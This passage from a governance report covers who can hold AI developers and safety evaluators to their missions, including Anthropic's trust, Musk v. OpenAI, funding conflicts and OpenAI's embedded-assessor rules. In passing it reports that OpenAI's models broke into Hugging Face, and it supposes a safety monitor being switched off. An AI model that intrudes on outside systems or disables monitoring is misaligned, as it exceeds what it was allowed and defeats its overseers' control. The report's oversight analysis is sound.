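loops also suspected that the trust agreement, which was not public at the time, contained a way for shareholders to dissolve the trust. Anthropic's own description of the trust supports this. It mentions "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust was therefore never beyond the shareholders' reach, even before the founders had their special share.

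Under the prospectus, Class F stock votes on matters put to stockholders generally, which do not include the election of Class T directors. The founders therefore cannot vote out a director the trust has elected, and their 50.1% does not by itself let them abolish the trust. Class E stock gives employees no money and no general vote, so it is harder to explain unless they have a part in some special decision. On Mowshowitz's reading, they do. The best interpretation is therefore that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust, but can obstruct its choice of a seventh director without anyone's help. Public investors do not appear able to overrule the trust on their own.

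There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The trust is an experiment, and five people who choose their own successors could do great damage if they went wrong. The founders and employees would judge the trust better than a fund manager who bought shares last month, since they understand the technology and many took their jobs because of the mission. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

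But the founders and employees also own stock. At the end of September, each founder held more than 240 million Class A shares, including options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic's trust tried to stop a profitable model against the founders' wishes, the employees might side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, and could use their formal vote to support them. The trust protects the mission fairly well against outside investors but much less well against the people who run the company.

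This balance will shift once most of the founders have left. The Class F share will then disappear, and the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point. If the most dangerous decisions about AI come in the next few years, the trust will face them while the founders still have the most power.

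### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their political campaigns as well as their ice cream. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought the company for $326 million in 2000. To win the founders over, it agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have an independent board and that Unilever would choose only a minority of its members. The board would protect the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever would run the finances and operations and appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

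The arrangement worked for about two decades, with some friction. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The board saw this as part of the company's social mission, but Unilever treated the sales as a business matter. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the local licensee, who carried on selling. The board sued. A federal judge in New York refused to block the deal while the case went on, because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and the licensee kept the business.

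The board sued again in November 2024. It claimed Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza, and had threatened to dismantle the board. In 2025 it added a claim that Unilever had decided to remove the chief executive, David Stever, over his support for the social mission and without the promised consultation. Unilever denied acting improperly. Greenfield resigned from the company that September, saying it had lost its independence.

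Unilever then spun off its ice-cream business as a new company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's in December 2025. Magnum said the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria for serving, after an outside review found weak controls at the charitable foundation linked to Ben & Jerry's. Mittal rejected the criticism and saw it as an attempt to weaken the board. The same month, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible.

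The owner wrote the term limit in the middle of a dispute, and its first effect was to remove the owner's leading critic, although term limits are ordinary good governance and a guardian whose members never leave can grow stale. The agreement of 2000 made the board responsible for protecting the social mission but gave it no control over the budget, the chief executive or even the company's public statements. Whenever the two sides disagreed about where social mission ended and business began, Unilever could act first and leave the board to sue.

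### How the three compare

| | OpenAI's Foundation and committee | Anthropic's trust | Ben & Jerry's independent board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing | Appoints all PBC directors and can remove them | Elects and removes three of seven directors; needs consent for the seventh | Chose its own successors until Magnum limited their terms; the owner appoints the chief executive |
| Vetoes | Can block a sale or a change of mission; the committee can halt a release | None of its own; acts through directors | Authority over mission and brand, which the owner disputed |
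| Information | The chair sees what PBC directors see; unclear how fast he hears of incidents | Notice of some major actions, under the certificate in force before the share sale | Depends heavily on the owner, which runs the business |
| Staff and money | A huge endowment, but no known oversight staff | Little is public | The owner controls the company's budget |
| Independence | Nearly the same people sit on both boards | No financial stake | Most members independent of the owner |
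| Who can overrule it | Its own board can give up the special shares | Founders and employees together | The owner, unless a court stops it |

OpenAI's Foundation has the strongest legal powers of the three, and could probably stop almost anything the company does. But most of the people who would have to use those powers also sit on the company's board. The Foundation could fix this fairly easily, because it can appoint separate directors and hire staff without anyone else's permission. The members of Anthropic's trust are properly separate from the company, but they have fewer powers, and the founders' position is part of the company's basic design. Ben & Jerry's is the least encouraging case, because its board was independent, determined and willing to go to court, and still lost most of what it fought for.

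### A cheap guardian for the example evaluator

An evaluator with 30 staff can give more powers to the guardian member, the outside charity already in its draft amendment clause, and doesn't need a trust or five classes of stock. Delaware law allows a nonprofit's certificate to give a member the right to elect and remove directors. The text below would be added to the protected provisions, so the board could not change it without the guardian's consent.

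| Text of the clause | What the words do |
|---|---|
| The guardian member shall appoint two of the nine directors. In any 12 months it may remove up to three others, for reasons that it publishes, and fill their seats. Its appointees shall never hold more than five seats. | Five seats are enough to replace the chief executive. They are too few to change the purpose, which takes seven. |
| It may suspend for up to 90 days any project that it believes to be outside the purpose, while the directors with no interest in the project reconsider it. | Lets the guardian act before the damage is done, unlike the board of Ben & Jerry's. |
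| The corporation shall send it all board papers, a quarterly list of contracts with the staff time spent on each, and any report of a serious incident within three days. It may interview any employee in private. | Covers the information that OpenAI's committee may have lacked in July 2026. |
| Each January the corporation shall pay it 1% of the year's budget. The corporation shall also place $200,000 in an account that the guardian controls, for legal costs. | Keeps the guardian working for most of a year, and able to sue, if the board stops paying. |
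| Nobody who decides on its behalf may work for the corporation or a developer, or own shares in a developer. | Keeps the two bodies apart. The two appointed directors report to the guardian but do not vote in it. |
| If it breaks this rule, or fails to answer a request for consent within 60 days, the charity named in the schedule shall replace it. The board may not set any other condition on who serves. | Removes a guardian that has gone to sleep, and blocks a term limit written to get rid of a critic. |

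One per cent of the evaluator's budget is $90,000. At the evaluator's own average cost, $60,000 would pay for somebody to spend one day a week on the work. The remaining $30,000 could pay for ten days of an outside technical reviewer's time at $1,500 a day and $15,000 worth of routine legal advice.

The guardian would probably have noticed the drift into product testing from the quarterly list of contracts. Suppose the list showed two people working on chatbot quality in the first year and six in the second. The guardian could ask the board for a recorded decision on whether this work reduces the risk of serious harm. If the board dismissed the question, the guardian could suspend the next contract and, as a last resort, replace three directors.

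A small charity may not want this much responsibility for another organisation, and it could misjudge a project it doesn't understand. The limits on its power reduce the damage, but a 90-day suspension might still lose the evaluator a customer. Several organisations could share the cost of a better guardian. Five evaluators of this size, each contributing the same $60,000 for staff, could together employ one full-time specialist. But if that specialist became too close to the developers, all five would lose their protection at once.

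## Who can go to court when the purpose is abandoned

A guardian that cannot persuade the board to return to its purpose may have to sue. A court will hear the claim only from somebody with standing, the legal right to bring it, and few people have standing to enforce a charity's purpose. This protects charities from suits by strangers with a grudge, but it also lets a board abandon its purpose unchallenged if the people entitled to sue never find out or cannot afford a lawyer.

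### Attorneys general and the Charity Commission

The state attorney general is the main enforcer of an American charity's purposes. California's attorney general can ask a court to stop a misuse of assets, recover money and remove directors, and has ten years to sue. New York's attorney general asked a court to dissolve the National Rifle Association.

An attorney general may still do nothing. Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, explained that an attorney general may not learn of wrongdoing, may not know the charity well enough to see its effect, and may be too busy to sue unless the public suffers serious harm. The attorney general in that case did not know whether the college's trustees were diverting its assets, but had decided that their plans would not be "detrimental to the public interest". Traynor held that he should have asked instead whether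 the plans fit the charity's purposes. An attorney general who values an AI company's contribution to the state's economy could make the same mistake.

Once the Charity Commission has opened a formal inquiry and found misconduct or mismanagement, it can suspend or remove trustees, order a bank not to release money and appoint a temporary manager, all without going to court. But it cannot run a charity in the trustees' place, so it can do little for someone whose only complaint is that the trustees are serving the purpose badly. Trustees and other people with an interest in an English charity can sue, but they normally need permission from the Commission or, if it refuses, from a High Court judge. This requirement filters out hostile suits, but it also makes suing harder for anyone who thinks the Commission has misjudged the case.

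### Directors and members

Three of the osteopathic college's 26 trustees opposed turning it into an ordinary medical school, and they sued the other 23. The attorney general argued that nobody else could bring such a case, but California's Supreme Court let it proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Traynor reasoned that trustees are few in number, responsible for the charity and well placed to notice a breach, so their suits are unlikely to amount to harassment. The college never went back to osteopathy and is now the medical school of the University of California, Irvine.

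A single director can therefore ask a California court to state the charity's purposes and forbid departures from them. The other directors may respond by voting the dissenter out. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that directors who lose their seats after suing can continue the case. The ruling doesn't help a director who loses the seat before suing, so a worried director has reason to see a lawyer early.

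Members can often sue on a nonprofit's behalf, but many nonprofits have no members apart from their directors. The example evaluator has a guardian member, which could probably sue in the evaluator's name. Any money won in the suit would go to the evaluator.

### Donors, shareholders and contract partners

Courts traditionally held that donors who give money outright have no further say in how it is used, but California has moved away from this rule. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, from January 2026, relies on a case in which a donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, which took the money but did not hire anyone qualified. A court let the donor sue, even though the attorney general could have done so instead. A donor must still show that the gift had a specific purpose,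 which is difficult if the only record is a bank transfer and an informal email.

Stockholders normally need 2% of a Delaware PBC's shares to enforce its balancing duty, and several can combine their holdings to reach that threshold. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. While OpenAI remains unlisted, its stockholders would need the full 2%, worth about $16 billion on Not For Private Gain's valuation. Investors who hold that much seldom want the company to give up profit. Those who did sue would also find it hard to overcome the safe harbour that protected MPower's directors.

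A party to a contract can enforce the promises in it, as the Ben & Jerry's board tried to do against Unilever, but has no general right to hold the other side to its mission.

Employees and the public usually cannot sue. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), the California Court of Appeal limited standing, apart from the attorney general's, to people with a special and definite interest in the charity. An employee who notices that the evaluator has drifted from its purpose must therefore persuade someone with standing to act, as must the people its tests are meant to protect.

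### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and left its board in 2018. He sued in August 2024, when he already had a competing AI company, xAI. Two of his 26 original claims against OpenAI and its leaders reached the jury: breach of charitable trust (putting his gifts to uses he had not agreed to) and unjust enrichment (keeping benefits to which they had no right). He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

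The two sides disagreed sharply about the founding promise. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) said that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had raised money on the explicit promise that OpenAI would never operate for private profit and would share its research openly. The judge's order describes some evidence for this. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop paying unless his co-founders committed themselves to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about it, and Brockman gave a similar assurance. That November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they switched to a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie".

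OpenAI denied that Musk's gifts came with any specific purpose that a court could enforce. Its lawyer told jurors that they were there "because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk had suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and Musk replied to neither. In its closing argument, reported in KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI asked why Musk had set up xAI as a for-profit company if he believed that this technology belonged in an open-source nonprofit.

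Brockman's notes are strong evidence that he doubted the assurances Musk was getting, but they do not show that an emailed assurance put a legal condition on Musk's money. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. By January 2026 she thought there was enough evidence for a trial.

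Musk changed the remedies he wanted shortly before that trial. In January he had sought more than $100 billion for himself. His expert's method was roughly this:

value of OpenAI's company × nonprofit's share of it × part of the nonprofit's value due to Musk's gifts

OpenAI (2026) pointed out in a court filing that the nonprofit would have had to pay, so the suit meant to rescue the charity would have drained its funds. In April Musk asked instead for five orders, none of which would give him any money. They would require OpenAI to honour its founding commitments under the court's continuing supervision, remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and remove him and Brockman from their posts in the company. The two men would hand their personal gains to the charity, and Microsoft and others who had profited at its expense would hand over theirs. The court would also undo the restructuring.

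These orders fitted the purpose of the suit much better, but they weakened Musk's standing. OpenAI objected that he was now making claims on the nonprofit's behalf, which the court had already ruled he could not do. It added that in California only a director, the attorney general or a large enough group of members can ask a court to remove a charity's director. It also argued that a judge would have to supervise the company's products and fundraising indefinitely, displacing the two attorneys general who had approved the restructuring.

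The jury never got that far, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation (Fortune, 2026). It was only advisory, because a judge decides claims of this kind. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Fortune, and formally adopted it on 20 May.

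Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust, so the cut-off was August 2021. The cut-off for unjust enrichment was August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jurors gave no reasons, but Musk's public comment in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" made it hard to argue that he learned of the problem later.

No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Jurors skipped that question, as the verdict form required, because they found that the claims were filed too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach the claim against Microsoft. They did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk deserved no remedy because he had behaved badly in trying to hire away its staff for a rival.

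Musk said that he would appeal. His claims about competition were still pending, so on 19 May he asked the court for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review covering events up to August 2026, reports that the court had not entered that judgment and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In July the judge appointed a mediator for all claims without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026), so a settlement could still end the dispute. If Musk does appeal, he will have to persuade the court to overturn a finding of fact, which appeal courts rarely do. xAI's appeal in the same period is a separate case about trade secrets.

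Time limits on suing work badly when an organisation drifts gradually from its purpose. The example evaluator took four years to move half its staff into product testing. Under a three-year limit, it would have been too late to challenge the first chatbot contract by the time most of the damage was visible, but a funder who sued over that contract straight away would have looked unreasonable. Each new contract might count as a new breach, but the evaluator could argue that everyone had accepted the work by the time a later contract was challenged.

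### Blue Cross of California

Public officials had more success with Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, sold about a fifth of the shares for roughly $500 million, and kept the rest. Blue Cross argued at first that it owed nothing to charity because it was still a nonprofit.

California's Department of Corporations, which regulated health insurers of this kind, disagreed, and consumer groups and legislators added to the pressure. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The department did not have to prove what anyone had promised a particular donor. It could also withhold the approval Blue Cross needed to finish the conversion, a power Musk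 lacked.

The settlement preserved the charity's money but not its control of the insurer. For health care, this was a reasonable exchange. The foundations lost the chance to make the insurer treat patients more generously, but they could spend $3 billion on clinics and research anywhere in California, whoever owned WellPoint.

Money is a much poorer substitute when the purpose is to make one company behave carefully. A foundation with $3 billion could pay for a great deal of AI safety research, but it could not make a developer postpone a dangerous release, and it might not want to if its endowment consisted of the developer's shares. OpenAI's agreement with California, which left the nonprofit with both shares and control, is therefore better in principle than a payment like Blue Cross's, provided the nonprofit uses its control.

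### What founders can arrange in advance

Musk's case might have gone differently with a proper grant agreement. Such an agreement should state the purpose of the money, say what counts as a breach and name the people who can enforce it.

Many funders include a clause requiring repayment after a breach, but these clauses recover little. If the foundation pays the example evaluator its $4 million a year in quarterly instalments, there is never much more than $1 million left to return. A demand for the last three years' grants would come to $12 million, which would bankrupt the evaluator, so the board would not believe the threat. A better clause stops further payments and passes any unspent money, along with test software that the grant paid for, to another charity. The donor in the UCLA case had done something similar, naming the university's San Francisco campus as the alternative recipient.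 The second charity then has a reason to watch the first, and a legal interest that should let it sue. It also has a reason to exaggerate any breach, so the agreement should give the evaluator 60 days to correct one before any money or software is transferred.

A court may refuse to hear a guardian that has no legal interest in the charity, even if it is named as an enforcer. Founders can make the guardian a member, as the example evaluator does, and also a party to the larger grant agreements. The guardian can then enforce an agreement even if the foundation no longer wants to.

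The agreement should also require prompt written notice of any new type of contract, transfer of important assets or proposed change of purpose. Musk and OpenAI disagreed about how much he had known. Altman had sent him an outline of the for-profit company, but the judge found no evidence that Altman told him the details of the profit cap or the transfer of "substantially all" the nonprofit's assets. A dated notice of those facts would have settled most of that dispute. Notice also protects the organisation, because a funder who receives it and does nothing will eventually lose the claim. Three years may be too short a time to bring a claim when an organisation moves away from its purpose gradually, but Delaware lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 agree on a longer period, up to 20 years. Ten years would be reasonable, because with a much longer period the board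 might have to defend decisions that nobody still there had made.

Staff will often be the first to see drift from the purpose, but the law only partly protects them if they report it. California protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a public agency or a supervisor. Since January 2026 it has also protected safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. Neither rule clearly covers an evaluator's employee who complains that half her colleagues now test chatbots, a change that may be legal. The evaluator should therefore promise in its employment contracts that anyone may report a suspected departure from the purpose to the guardian, that no confidentiality agreement prevents this, and that nobody will lose pay or a job for it. An employee who loses pay or her job for reporting can then sue for breach of contract, even though she cannot sue to enforce the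 purpose.

All these rights cost money to use, and an opponent can abuse them. *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* (Blumberg) reports that OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs after a judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets case before trial. That is a ninth of the example evaluator's yearly budget and five times the guardian's legal fund. A developer could give the evaluator $10,000 for "independent testing", wait for a report it disliked, and sue as a disappointed donor. It might not need to win, because the evaluator would have to pay to defend itself.

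The evaluator can make this harder by refusing gifts from developers and by accepting small donations only for its general purposes, on terms that give donors no right to enforce those purposes. It can also require mediation before any suit under a grant agreement. Its largest funder would keep the right to sue, but could do as much damage by not renewing the grant.

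## Funding limits and conflict-of-interest rules

The example evaluator has $3 million in reserve. If its largest funder withheld the $4 million grant and the board cut nothing, the reserve would last nine months:

12 months × $3 million ÷ $4 million a year = 9 months

In practice the board would have to act much sooner, because laying people off costs money and a new grant can take half a year to arrange. Non-financial ties can also bias an evaluator, and some never appear in its accounts.

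### Ties to developers and funders

An evaluator that charges developers fees may lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report. It can depend even more on access to unreleased models than on fees. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, takes no money from AI companies, but it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed in its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account. Free computing also ties METR to developers, which give it "significant free tokens", the units of text they normally charge for.

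Staff may own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there. Shares in a rival are a problem too, since a damaging report on one developer could help the others. Staff who hope to work for a developer, where pay is usually much higher, also have a reason to be gentle with it.

Family and social ties are common in a field this small. In 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. Disclosing these ties let readers consider them when judging the grant, but it could not make the decision independent.

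### Who pays for AI safety work

The AI safety field has depended heavily on Coefficient Giving for most of its history. Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. Some smaller funds pass on its money, so an evaluator with grants from five funds may have fewer than five independent sources of funding.

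The OpenAI Foundation is far richer but has given much less to AI safety. Its equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that nearly all of this went to community groups, for work such as teaching people about AI. In March 2026 the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over a year for causes including health research and reducing the harms of AI. It had already committed $25 billion without a timetable.

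An evaluator of OpenAI that accepted a grant from the Foundation would have a funder with a financial stake in its results. If a bad test result reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than the minimum it promised to give away in that year.

Anthropic's shares are becoming a third large source of money. If the seven founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their wealth, their stock alone would supply about $112 billion at the November 2026 offering price. They have not promised all of it to AI safety. Some existing donors made money from Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR lists among its supporters.

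An evaluator with several funders could still lose most of its income if AI companies fell in value, because the funders' wealth may all depend on those companies. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, organisations that relied on its money suddenly lost that funding.

### What three evaluators accept

METR began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Longterm Wiki puts its share of one large grant, from a fund called the Audacious Project, at $17 million. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This rules out gifts from Anthropic's founders while they work there, but still allows a grant from an early investor.

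Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, charges developers a market fee. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on results, as well as separate grants and investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer takes no part in evaluating it.

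Two months later Apollo left the charity that had housed it and became a PBC. It argued that a nonprofit could not meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026), and it raised money from investors to build software that monitors AI agents. The new company bought intellectual property from the charity at a price set by an outside valuer. As with the sale of test software discussed earlier, the charity kept the value of the tools but no longer held the tools themselves.

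Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats, and later two of six, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. They can argue for the mission but cannot outvote the other directors. Apollo plans to sell its software first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, some of which it may evaluate. Its published conflict rules do not mention product sales, although a large software contract could affect its judgement as much as a grant could.

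FAR.AI is a charity that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy. It relies on philanthropy to stay independent, according to its *We are committed to transparency*.

| | METR | Apollo Research | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | PBC since January 2026 | Nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) |
| Main sources of money | Donations | Fees, investors and some grants | Donations |
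| Policy on developers' money | Refuses payment, accepts free computing | Accepts market-rate fees, refuses side grants and investments | Relies on philanthropy instead |
| Main remaining risk | Developers control access | Customers for its software may also be companies it tests | Donors may leave or change their priorities |

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a test made up of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, most written by outside mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revised its paper around the same time to thank OpenAI for its support.

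Most readers and many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI paid for the test. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch, writing as Meemi, complained about this on LessWrong. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have privileged access, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part if they had. OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally.

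Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted the group had made a mistake. Its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have insisted on telling contributors. Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 as a check. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access at the start. When it added a harder set of problems later in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's role and withheld the answers to 20 of them from the company.

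Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. Because of the secrecy, however, outsiders could not tell how much of the first score to believe. A developer can reasonably pay for a difficult test, provided everyone who writes the problems or reads the results knows who paid and who has seen the answers.

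### OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. The published protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, publication and dispute resolution.

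A cooling-off period temporarily bars someone who has worked for one side from working for the other. It suits individuals better than whole organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* recounts that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor's owners may hope for another offer, and moving one employee off the project doesn't change that. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

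Apollo's publication rights are the clearest. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits on its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". In a dispute this may be Apollo's best protection, because OpenAI would have to defend a refusal in public. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a dangerous flaw, but without a firm time limit OpenAI could use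 it to postpone any embarrassing result.

The rules leave OpenAI a great deal of control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI agrees the scope of each assessment and in many cases approves the team members. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run, which is a narrower scope than it had proposed. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

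The rules on talking to staff are the most worrying. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that somebody switched off a safety monitor. Under the terms described in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so she cannot discuss it without her employer finding out. Apollo can publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm it. Assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, so they may never learn of such an engineer.

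Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees are likely to be more careful around assessors. OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that the field has no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is a fair defence of a first trial, but the trial's terms fall well short of what Altman promised.

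### Rules for the example evaluator

The example evaluator is too small to negotiate the way OpenAI can, so it needs to decide its terms before a developer makes an offer. The board would adopt the rules below as policy. The guardian member would have to approve any exception, and the evaluator would publish each one.

| Text of the rule | What the words do |
|---|---|
| Directors and staff shall declare all pay, travel, gifts and shares they receive from a developer, any job talks with one, and any partner or close relative who works for or invests in one. They shall report changes within 14 days. | Covers ties at home as well as at work. |
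| Each report shall name who paid for it, what the developer supplied free, and any remaining ties among the people who worked on it. No contract may keep a payer's identity secret. | Would have prevented the secrecy over FrontierMath. |
| Nobody with a tie to a developer shall plan, carry out, review or vote on work about that developer. | Recusal covers the whole job, because a tester can shape a result long before the board sees it. |
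| Directors and testing staff shall hold no stake in any developer, except through broad index funds. Recruits have six months to sell and shall do no testing until they have. | Includes shares in rivals. |
| Nobody shall assess a developer for which they worked in the past two years. If the leader of an assessment joins that developer within a year, the evaluator shall publish the fact and have somebody else recheck the work. | Sets a cooling-off period for arrivals, and makes departures visible. |
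| No funder shall pay for more than a third of a year's spending, and developers together for no more than 30%. Free computing counts at list price. Funders whose wealth comes mainly from the same company count as one. Grant money above the limit shall go into reserve. | Limits dependence without forcing the evaluator to refuse a generous grant. |
| No developer may block the evaluator's conclusions. A developer may have 30 days to correct errors and request the removal of secrets, and up to 90 days to fix a dangerous flaw. The report shall describe what it omits and why. | Guarantees publication, with a time limit. |
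| If the two sides disagree about an omission, a reviewer whom both named when they signed the contract shall decide within 14 days. | Takes the last word away from the developer. |

The disclosure rule follows university practice. MIT (2017) adds up what a researcher receives from one company, including pay, sponsored travel and shares, and advises staff to disclose when in doubt. It also has a conflicts officer and a committee. An evaluator with 30 staff could have its operations manager handle conflicts and send difficult cases to the guardian.

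Under the ban on holdings, the director who owns shares in a developer would have to sell them or leave the board. This is stricter than asking her to leave the room for one vote, but almost everything the evaluator does affects some developer's value. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so a former employee may be unable to sell them within six months. The board could offer that person other work or ask the guardian for an exception.

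The cooling-off rule mostly covers people who join the organisation from a developer, because a ban on leaving to join one would probably be unenforceable in California. The rule has a drawback, since a developer's recent employees know its systems best. They could still explain those systems to the testers, provided they do not design the tests or write the conclusions.

The cap on funding would cost the example evaluator the most. Its foundation now pays for 44% of spending. With $5 million from other sources, the evaluator could spend only $2.5 million of the foundation's $4 million and would put the remaining $1.5 million into reserve. Yearly spending would fall from $9 million to $7.5 million, enough for 25 staff. After one year the reserve would be $4.5 million. If the foundation then left, the reserve could replace the lost $2.5 million a year for almost 22 months.

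Five jobs is a lot to lose for protection against something that may never happen, so the board should phase in the cap over perhaps three years while it looks for other funders. Growing the budget would usually be a less painful way to comply than cutting it, but only if the new money does not come from developers. Their $2.25 million would already be 30% of the smaller budget. The $1.5 million contract for software to detect help with biological weapons would raise their share to about 42%, so the evaluator could accept it only by giving up other developer work.

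### Whether independence costs access and expertise

Strict rules may keep an evaluator independent but leave it poorly informed. METR takes no fees from developers, but its founder, Barnes, explains that it competes with them for staff because it must understand increasingly complex safety arguments. Outsiders also get little time. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A developer's own employees would have had far more time and could have asked colleagues.

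Accepting fees does not necessarily get an evaluator better access. METR got access to OpenAI without charging for its work, while Apollo, which normally charges, still had to accept a list of approved interviewees. Developers decide on access largely according to what they are willing to reveal, so an evaluator can refuse their money without losing much access. But an evaluator that pays well below the market will lose its best people to developers, so a ban on fees works only if donors fund competitive salaries.

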